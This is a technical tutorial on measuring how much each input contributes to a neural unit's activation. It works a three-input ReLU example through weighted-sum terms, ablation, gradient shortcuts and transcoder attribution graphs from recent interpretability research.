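# Measuring how much each input contributes to a neuron's activation

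## The neuron, its inputs and its threshold

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce one output. A neural network consists of many connected neurons, and people trying to explain what a trained network is doing often need to know how much each input contributed to a single neuron's output. If the neuron only added up its weighted inputs, each input's contribution would be its weighted value. But the nonlinear function often works as a threshold, holding the output at or near zero until the sum is high enough. This makes "contribution" much harder to define, and researchers have proposed several definitions, which disagree even about a neuron with three inputs.

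### The formula and a small example

Call the incoming numbers the neuron's inputs, x₁ to xₙ. Training settles a weight wᵢ for each input and one further constant, the bias b. The pre-activation z is the weighted sum plus the bias, and the activation a is what the nonlinear function f makes of it:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = f(z)

We call anything of this form a "unit", whether or not it is a neuron in the original network. An "input" is always one of the numbers xᵢ. People also use "input" for the whole image or prompt that a network runs on, but we call that a "case".

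The oldest choice of f is a step function. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) modelled a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when its excitation exceeds a threshold. In modern notation, the activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The step function discards how far the sum exceeds the threshold. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps that information, because ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

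Here is a ReLU unit with three inputs:

a = ReLU(5x₁ + 4x₂ − 1x₃ − 6)

In case A, all three inputs equal 1. The weighted terms are 5, 4 and −1, which sum to 8, and the bias is −6, so z = 2 and a = 2. Case B differs only in x₂, which is 0. The weighted terms now sum to 4, so z = −2 and a = 0.

### The bias as a threshold

This unit is active exactly when 5x₁ + 4x₂ − x₃ is greater than 6. The bias of −6 is a threshold of 6 moved to the other side of the inequality. One can say that the weighted sum must exceed 6, or that the pre-activation, which already includes the bias, must exceed 0; the two descriptions pick out the same cases. (A positive bias does the reverse. The unit is then on when all its inputs are zero, and it takes inputs with negative terms to switch it off.)

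The margin is the distance between the pre-activation and the threshold in a given case. In case A the unit is 2 above its threshold, and in case B it is 2 below. Losing a small input may turn off a unit that is just above its threshold but not one that is far above it, so how much the unit's state depends on any one input can differ a good deal between cases, even with the same weights.

Negative weights also affect the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts assumed at first that a single active inhibitory connection prevents a cell from firing, however much excitation it receives. They also considered "relative" inhibition, in which each active inhibitory connection raises the threshold by one, and proved that for any net built on one assumption, a net built on the other can give the same results, though it may give them at a different time. Modern units use relative inhibition. In the example,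 when x₃ = 1, the other two inputs must supply more than 7 instead of more than 6. Under absolute inhibition, x₃ would have shut the unit off in case A and fully explained the result, but its role is much less definite when it only subtracts 1.

The bias can also be treated as an input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a model without biases can simulate one with them by keeping an extra dimension whose value is always 1. The example would then have a fourth input, fixed at 1, with a weight of −6. The unit would behave the same way, but the largest term in case A would come from a constant input.

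### Other activation functions

A ReLU's bias does two jobs at once. It sets the level that the weighted sum must reach, and it subtracts the same amount from the activation of every case that gets there. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain why one might want to separate these. They consider a unit that should detect some property, where the pre-activation is high when the property is present and low, though not always below zero, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets some of the false alarms through. Making the bias more negative gets rid of them, but then the unit also understates every genuine detection. Their remedy is the JumpReLU, a function from earlier work, which is zero until z passes a set level θ and is z itself after that:

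JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Replacing both the ReLU and the bias in the example with a JumpReLU with θ = 6 leaves case B at 0 but raises case A from 2 to 8. The unit still switches on for the same cases, with the same margins, but there is four times as much activation to divide among the inputs. The activation also can't take any value between 0 and 6, so an arbitrarily small change in one input at the threshold can change the activation by 6.

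Two smooth functions are common in language models. The SiLU is z times the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the SiLU for networks that learn to play games, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The GELU is z times Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016).

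Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, derives the GELU and the SiLU from one idea. Suppose a unit transmits z only if z exceeds a random threshold. The average transmitted signal is then z times the probability that z exceeds the threshold. A normally distributed threshold gives the GELU, a logistic one gives the SiLU, and one fixed at zero gives the ReLU. The same calculation with a threshold fixed at θ gives the JumpReLU. Under this interpretation, the GELU and SiLU still have thresholds, but these vary randomly instead of being fixed.

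Applied to the example, the functions give these activations:

| Activation function | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
| JumpReLU (no bias, θ = 6) | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | 8 | 0 |
| SiLU | z σ(z) | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| GELU | z Φ(z) | 1.95 | −0.05 |

The small negative numbers in the last column reflect the shape of the SiLU, which, as Elfwing and colleagues note, falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28 and rises back towards zero as z falls further. Below that point, raising the pre-activation z lowers the activation a, so an input with a positive weight can raise z while lowering a.

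### What counts as an input in a language model

In a simple network, the inputs of a unit are the data or the activations of the previous layer. In a modern language model, one has to choose what to count as the inputs. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is fixed for that token. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. The neurons are in the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers.

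Taken literally, the inputs of such a neuron are the coordinates of the stream, of which a large model has thousands. They are poor material for an explanation. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. But because the stream r is a sum, the neuron's weighted sum splits in another way. If e is the token's embedding, aⱼ the activation of an earlier unit and dⱼ the vector which that unit adds to the stream, then

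w · r = w · e + a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + …

Each earlier unit now acts as an input with value aⱼ and weight w · dⱼ. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights because they are not among the model's parameters and have to be computed by multiplying out the path through the stream. Information from other tokens fits into the same sum if we treat the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on each of the others) as fixed. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer uses it, by a factor that depends on the stream's contents. The factor is constant within one case, but it shifts a little when any input changes.

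The earlier units in this sum need not be neurons, and other units are often better because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A likely reason for this mixing is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, sparser network on the model's internal activity, hoping that each of its units, called features, will stand for one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder learns features that reconstruct the activity at one place in the model, while a transcoder learns features that approximate an MLP layer's computation.

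In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only around a hundred features are active at any one token. Each feature applies a JumpReLU to a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it fits the formula above, with a sharp threshold. Its inputs are earlier features, token embeddings and "error" terms, which represent the part of the original model's activity that the features do not reproduce. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group feed features that promote the right first letters, and those feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Asking how much each letter contributed to a "say DAG" feature is like asking how much x₁, x₂ and x₃ contributed to a unit, but the answer describes a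 replacement for the original model. When the largest transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model replaced its MLP layers, it picked the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To analyze a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms, which make the outputs match exactly, though the mechanism may still differ.

Neurons in recent language models also depart from the simple formula by having two sets of incoming weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models with such neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. One weighted sum goes through a SiLU or GELU and acts as a gate, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other weighted sum. With SiLU, if the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3, so the activation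 can be strongly negative even when the gate's value is large and positive. Each input can affect the activation through both sums. Some of these models, such as OLMo, have no bias terms, which leaves the gate's threshold at zero. Most definitions of a contribution are easiest to state for the simple neuron, and applying them to gated neurons also requires deciding how to split a product.

### Contribution to the unit, contribution to the output

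How much an input contributes to a unit is a different question from how much the unit contributes to the network's output. The two are easy to confuse because the same methods are used for both. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for interpretability, has separate headings for them. "Neuron attribution" covers the contribution of each input to the activation of a particular hidden neuron, and "layer attribution" covers the contribution of each neuron in a layer to the model's output. If every weight leading out of the example unit were zero, the unit would contribute nothing to the network's output, but its activation in case A would still be 2, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ would contribute to that activation just as before.

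Even Captum's headings do not completely separate an input's contribution to a neuron's activation from its influence on the output through that neuron. Captum lists conductance under neuron attribution, but conductance measures the influence on the output. If a unit has no outgoing weights, every input has zero conductance because none can affect the output through that unit, though inputs can still contribute to its activation. Measuring those contributions requires leaving out everything after the unit.

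### Two questions about the example

It is hard to say which input mattered most in case A. The weight of x₁ is the largest, but case B shows that the unit is off without x₂. Together they contribute 9, far more than the unit's activation of 2, and it is unclear which contribution the bias should be deducted from.

It is harder to say what kept the unit off in case B. Only x₂ differs from case A, but it is zero here and adds nothing to the sum. The input x₃ lowers the sum by only 1. The bias lowers it by 6, but it did the same in case A, when the unit was on.

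There are four main views of what an input's contribution is, and they lead to different answers. In the first, it is the input's term in the weighted sum, its value times its weight, regardless of what the threshold then does to the total. In the second, it is how much the activation changes when the input is given another value and the unit is rerun. In the third, it is the input's share of the activation, where the shares of all the inputs must add up to the activation minus its value at a chosen baseline, a set of reference values for the inputs. In the fourth, an input contributes by belonging to sets of inputs that together cross the threshold. This idea is already present in the first theorem of McCulloch and Pitts, which describes a cell's firing by listing every combination of excitatory connections large enough to trigger it.

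## The view that a contribution is a term in the weighted sum

The most direct way to divide up the pre-activation is to read the terms off the formula. In case A it is 5 + 4 − 1 − 6 = 2, so x₁ contributed 5, x₂ contributed 4, x₃ contributed −1 and the bias contributed −6. In case B the terms are 5, 0, −1 and −6.

This view is appealing because it involves no guesswork. Before the nonlinear function, a unit is a sum, and each term is exactly what its input adds to that sum. Calculating the terms doesn't require choosing a baseline or rerunning the network. The terms also don't depend on one another, so x₁ contributes 5 in both cases, whatever the value of x₂. If the unit is on and its function is a ReLU, the terms add up to the activation as well. They also do in the JumpReLU version of the example, where 5, 4 and −1 add up to 8. With a SiLU, however, the terms add up to 2 while the activation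 is 1.76.

Because the terms add, a single unit can't detect in one step that two numbers sum to 5 when some of its inputs carry the first number and others carry the second. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, because the two pairs of pre-activations have the same total. Ameisen and colleagues use this to explain part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers. The replacement model has features for the intermediate steps, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

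This view implicitly treats zero as the value at which an input does nothing, because a term is zero when its input is zero. Suppose someone recorded x₂ on a scale that reads one higher, so that it is 2 in case A and 1 in case B, and changed the bias to −10 to compensate. The unit would behave exactly as before, but the term for x₂ in case A would be 8 instead of 4, making it larger than the term for x₁. If the input is a temperature, there may be no good reason to prefer one zero to another. For a transcoder feature, zero means that the feature is off, which is a much more natural baseline.

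### Extending the sum across layers

Many of the units that matter to a feature in a language model are several layers below it. Each can affect the feature directly through the residual stream, with the virtual weight described earlier, and indirectly through the MLP layers in between, which contain thousands of nonlinear neurons. One can take a derivative through these neurons and multiply it by the earlier unit's activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, object that the result describes only the input it was computed on. If a feature for Polish surnames matters on one input, the derivative doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect.

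They solved this by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder feature reads the stream before an MLP layer and writes to it afterwards, so the calculation no longer includes the original neurons. An earlier feature can still act through the layers in between, but it does so through other features, each a unit with its own term. Only the stream and the attention layers remain between one feature and the next.

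An earlier feature's contribution through the stream is its activation times the virtual weight. That weight is now the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector, which it writes to the stream, and the later feature's encoder vector, which holds its incoming weights. Only the activation varies from case to case. For routes through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues took the attention pattern as given, and they treated the rescaling before each layer as approximately multiplying by a constant.

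Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs on the same logic. For one case, the calculation goes like this:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one.
2. Run the original model on the case and add the error terms to the MLP layers' outputs as constants.
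3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the stream to rescale it) at the values they have in this case. Everything that happens between features is now linear.
4. Pick a target feature t and run a backward pass from its encoder vector. A backward pass is the standard procedure for computing derivatives from a later point in a network to all earlier ones. This one stops at every nonlinearity: the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators. It shows how much any vector written to the stream at an earlier point would add to the target's pre-activation.
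5. For each active source feature s, apply that result to the source's decoder vectors, add up over the layers it writes to, and multiply by the source's activation.

The outcome is the edge from s to t:

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and wₛₜ is a sum over all the linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two tokens. Token embeddings and error terms get edges in the same way, but they have no activation to multiply by.

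Suppose x₁ is an earlier feature at the same token as the example unit, with an activation of 1. Its weight of 5 might consist of 3 through the stream and 2 through an attention head (tokens can attend to themselves). The 2 is the head's weight at full attention, 4, multiplied by an attention weight of 0.5. The edge is therefore 1 × (3 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.

The edges into a target must add up to its pre-activation, for the same reason that a neuron's weighted sum splits into virtual-weight terms. Every vector in the stream comes from an embedding, a feature or an error term and reaches the target only through fixed linear maps, so the pre-activation splits into one number per source. (The formula that Ameisen and colleagues print for this sum leaves out the activation aₛ, evidently by mistake. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula.)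 If the transcoder has biases, they add constant terms, like the −6 in the example.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already shown that each node in their graphs equals the sum of its incoming edges, provided that the transcoder makes no errors and the graph includes every path. They computed the routes through the stream and each attention head separately, whereas the later formula sums all the routes at once. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the later formula gives more reliable attributions. It also takes little compute, since one backward pass gives all the edges into a target. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) needed between a few seconds and a minute or two per graph for Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call the edge values exact as long as the attention patterns and denominators stay fixed.

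### The same edges in models that process images

The formula also works for inputs other than text. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-4B, a vision-language model that turns each picture into 256 image tokens and processes them together with the words. The embeddings of the image tokens become additional sources. The graph is harder to read because an image token has no text to read. To work out which part of the picture a feature responds to, they used maps of the vision encoder's attention, and they relied on human experts to assemble the circuits.

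In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues traced how image encoders, including CLIP's, recognise abstract concepts in icons. In one example, features for fire and for a face lead to "angry". The paper defines the weight as the derivative of the target's activation, not of its pre-activation. The two derivatives are equal when a unit of the kind it uses is active, but the activation's derivative is zero when the unit is off, so even x₁ would contribute nothing in case B. The paper also follows only positive edges back from the output, which would exclude x₃ in case A. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the decomposition to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and treats one prompt at one step as a case.

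### Direct and total effects

An edge measures a direct effect, which is what the source adds to the target without going through any other feature. The total effect also includes indirect routes. Suppose that x₂ in the example is a ReLU feature whose only input is x₁, with a weight of 1. The edge from x₁ to the unit is still 5. But if x₁ were 0, x₂ would be 0 too, and the pre-activation would fall from 2 to −7. The total effect of x₁ on the pre-activation is therefore 9, with 5 coming directly and 4 through x₂.

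Direct effects add up to the pre-activation because each route into the unit is counted once, under the last feature on it. Total effects don't, because they can count the same route more than once. In the example, x₁ would get 9 and x₂ would get 4, and both totals would include the 4 that passes through both features.

To estimate total influence from a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the edges into each unit sum to 1, and add up the products along all paths. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are

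N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of N covers the paths of one length. In the JumpReLU version of the example, the rescaled edges are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With x₂ depending entirely on x₁, the influence of x₁ is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9. This is a useful score for deciding which parts of a large graph to keep, but it is no longer a term in a sum, and the sign has gone.

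Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Features for "accountant" were already active before the article. They might have promoted "an" directly, or worked through other features that promote "a" or "an". The researchers took cases in which a model had chosen the wrong article and multiplied the activations of the "accountant" features by five. When the rest of the model could change in response, it got "an" right much more often. When they froze all the other features, leaving only direct effects, the change hurt as often as it helped. The edges from "accountant" to "an" therefore leave out most of the feature's effect.

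Whether an effect counts as direct or indirect also depends on the choice of units. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced the whole path and affected later features directly. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it leaves out the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another in the layer-by-layer version. If the original model also does this, the shorter graph's edges describe that model incorrectly, even though they are exact for the replacement model.

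### Error terms

The error terms guarantee that the edges add up exactly, however poor the transcoder is. If the features reproduced only a tenth of an MLP layer's output, the error term would supply the rest. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. In the graphs, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can say what they represent.

The errors can also be large. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, against about 11.5% for the best one on their 18-layer model. Errors also accumulate along paths. In an 18-layer-model graph for a sentence about telephone interviews with patent examiners, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer,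 only 37% traced back to the prompt. In an extreme case, where Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

A graph made from the model's own neurons avoids the problem, since there is nothing to reconstruct, but it requires keeping far more units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders on 30 prompts, using equal numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 units active, which is roughly what people can work with, one family of transcoders (Gemma Scope) left less of the influence to errors than the neurons did. Another family did not, so whether a transcoder is worth using despite its errors seems to depend on the transcoder.

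### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens and not why it moved. In the small example, half of the head's possible contribution reached the unit because the attention weight was 0.5, but whatever set that weight gets no credit for doing so. This may also explain why the word "National" has hardly any measured influence on the output in the "DAG" example from the previous section. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

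Sometimes the graph leaves out the step that most needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the model picked out that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Likewise, when the model chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and skipped the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that for many prompts this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

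*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills the gap by applying the weighted sum to attention. An attention head scores each available token by comparing a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from the other token (the key). Both vectors are linear functions of the stream, so if the stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. As before, the terms add up exactly once biases and errors have their own terms. The method also records how much of each edge's contribution went through each head.

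In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that copied the name combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only within the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The multiple-choice answer depended on "correct answer" features that made the model attend to the right option. The researchers could not tell where those features came from, because error nodes hid their inputs.

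Another of their cases shows how much information an ordinary edge can leave out. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The features that lead to the two answers get much of their input from the word "banana", and the particular inputs don't explain why one answer wins. The difference is in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

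The method has its own drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues put sparse autoencoder features at every layer to keep each edge one layer long. These features don't replace the MLP layers, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The terms also account for the attention score, not the attention weight. A softmax function turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. If two tokens have equal scores, a pair of features that adds 2 to the first token's score raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.88. If the first token is already 2 ahead, the same 2 raises its weight only from 0.88 to 0.98. As with a unit and its threshold, the contributions are exact up to the nonlinear function but show little about their effect on its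 output.

Other work tries to make attention easier to decompose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparse units, much as transcoders replace MLP layers, and recovers a clear graph for the "Aunt Sally" type of behaviour in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with such attention units for Qwen3-1.7B. A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to attend to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, this version needed 16.1 times fewer token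 pairs than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attribution, though its graphs explain the retrained model and not the original.

Frozen attention is still common in practice. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and computing their graphs. The library freezes the attention patterns, and the paper lists attributing attention as an important next step.

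## The view that a contribution is the effect of changing the input

In case B the weighted term for x₂ is 0, but most people would say x₂ is the reason the unit is off, because the unit would have been on if x₂ had been 1. The causal view defines contribution by the same reasoning. An input contributed to an activation if the activation would have been different without it, and the contribution is the size of the difference.

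Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, an effect depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened otherwise. Outside a computer, people usually have to guess what would have happened otherwise. With a neural network, they can change a number and run the computation again. If r is the replacement for xᵢ, the contribution of xᵢ is

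a(x) − a(x with xᵢ = r)

Researchers call the replacement an ablation. The result depends heavily on the choice of r.

### What to replace the input with

Zero ablation sets the input to 0. In case A, removing x₁ lowers the pre-activation from 2 to −3, so the activation falls from 2 to 0 and x₁ contributes 2. Removing x₂ turns case A into case B, so x₂ also contributes 2. Removing x₃ raises the activation to 3, so x₃ contributes −1. The first two inputs contribute equally despite their different weights because the ReLU keeps the activation from falling below 0, so removing either one can lower it by at most 2. For the same reason, the three effects sum to 3, although the activation is 2.

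Mean ablation sets the input to its average over some dataset. If each input averages 0.8, the contributions are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.2. They are again in the same order as the weights, because the unit stays above its threshold each time. They also add up to the effect of replacing all three inputs at once, which lowers the activation by 1.6, from 2 to 0.4.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, which usually differs from the original in one respect. In Mueller's example, a model reads "The manager" and should continue with "is". We replace a neuron's activation with its value for "The managers" and measure how far the model shifts towards "are". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several names for this method, including activation patching, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

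| Replacement value in case A | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Mean (0.8) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Value in case B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With case B as the source, x₂ gets all the credit because no other input differs. In reverse, giving x₂ its case A value in case B raises the activation from 0 to 2, so the low value of x₂ contributed −2. This clearly shows what kept the unit off, but only relative to case A.

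Like the weighted terms, the result of zero ablation depends on where an input's scale puts zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model's components, though Mueller makes an exception for sparse autoencoder features, which are normally at zero. Mean and counterfactual ablation don't depend on where zero is, because their replacement values shift with the scale.

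In a transformer, zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation for cutting a model down to the parts that a task needs, and finds that zero ablation requires keeping more components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute part of this damage to "spoofing", in which an ablation not only removes information but also supplies a value that is inconsistent with the rest of the model's activity. They propose using whichever constant harms the model's performance least. Zero, mean and resample ablation typically do much more harm than this constant does.

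### Small changes and the gradient shortcut

Considering a very small change in an input avoids the need to choose a replacement value. The derivative ∂a/∂xᵢ is the change in the activation per unit of small change in xᵢ. In case A the derivatives are 5, 4 and −1, the same as the weights, because an active ReLU passes on every small change in full. (In case B they are all zero, a problem discussed in a later section.) A derivative measures sensitivity and does not account for the size of the input. If x₁ were 3 instead of 1, its derivative would still be 5.

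Multiplying the derivative by the planned change δ gives an estimate of what an ablation would do:

a(xᵢ + δ) − a(xᵢ) ≈ δ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Setting x₁ to zero means that δ = −1, so the estimated loss is 5, but the true loss is 2. The activation falls at a rate of 5 only until x₁ reaches 0.6, where the unit switches off and the activation stays at zero. For mean ablation, δ is −0.2 and the estimated loss of 1.0 is exactly right. With zero as the replacement value, the shortcut gives 5, 4 and −1, the same as the weighted terms. So for an active ReLU unit, the weighted terms also estimate the effects of zero ablation, and they are accurate as long as no ablation crosses the threshold.

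The shortcut is popular because real ablations are slow, since testing each component of a model takes at least one run. When applied inside models, the shortcut is called attribution patching, and it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) defines it as the difference between a component's activations in the two cases, multiplied by the derivative of the model's output in the original case, and averaged over pairs of cases.

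Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the error. For a single input it is

½ δ² · ∂²a/∂xᵢ² + remainder

Zhang and Wang propose calculating the first part, which depends on how the slope changes, and adding it to the estimate. This can't help the ReLU unit, whose slope is constant on each side of the threshold and jumps at the threshold. Their analysis assumes a smooth function, such as the SiLU. Even with a SiLU, removing x₁ in case A is too large a change for the correction to work well. The true loss is 1.90, but the shortcut gives 5.45 and the corrected shortcut gives 4.83. They also describe a version that splits the change into steps and recalculates the derivatives at each one. For the ReLU unit, two steps reduce the estimate from 5 to 2.5, and five steps give the correct 2.

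The shortcut can also miss large effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways this happens in language models. When attention is saturated, a small change makes almost no difference even though a large one would. In other cases, positive and negative effects can cancel out. The section on predicting interventions covers how often such errors matter in practice.

These methods usually explain the model's output, but they can also explain the activation of a single unit. Mueller did this with a feature in the small language model Pythia-70M that helps it continue numbered lists. The feature had no incoming edges in an earlier graph that targeted the model's output. When Mueller targeted the feature itself, the graph showed a chain from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences.

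One reason for the difference is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

### Redundant inputs

Removing inputs one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose a step unit has the same weights but a threshold of 2. In case A its weighted sum is 8, so its activation is 1. The sum is 3 without x₁ and 4 without x₂, so the unit stays on either way and both inputs score zero, just as they would if the unit were always on. Removing both lowers the sum to −1 and turns the unit off, so together they account for the whole activation.

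Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. One response is to hold x₂ at 0 and then remove x₁, which does turn the unit off. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses the Halpern–Pearl theory of causation, which allows such comparisons and handles these examples better than asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause.

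The problem depends on the activation function as well as on the inputs. With the same threshold of 2, a ReLU unit's activation would fall by 5 without x₁ and by 4 without x₂, because it keeps rising above the threshold. The step unit's output stays the same when either input is removed, because the step function is flat above the threshold. Mueller expects ablation studies to miss many components because of redundancy, but concedes that the effects of multiple causes in a network usually add together. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

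Backup mechanisms are better documented. When GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", some of its attention heads contribute more if others have been ablated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the heads' effects on the model's preference for the right name. Ablating the main group of name-copying heads raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31. It changed another's from −0.36 to 0.24, so that head went from harmful to helpful.

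Ablation removes an input from a case where the others are present. One can also do the opposite and add the input to a case where the others are absent. The two tests give different answers for x₁:

| Unit | Removing x₁ from case A | Adding x₁ = 1 when all inputs are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Step, threshold 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first unit needs x₁ and x₂ together, so removing either one changes its activation but adding one alone does not. The second needs only one of them, so the results are reversed. Mueller recommends running both tests, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. In the GPT-2 experiment, one head ranked first of 144 when the researchers added it to a run on different names (an effect of 2.575), but twelfth when they removed it from the normal run (0.294).

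### Ablating groups and averaging over cases

Ablating groups of inputs is an obvious remedy if single ablations miss redundant inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a group's joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more inputs. In case A with zero ablation, x₁ and x₂ have effects of 2 each but a joint effect of 2, so their interaction is −2. Each of them has an interaction of +1 with x₃, and the three-way interaction is −1. The individual effects of the three inputs sum to 3, so their joint effect is 3 − 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

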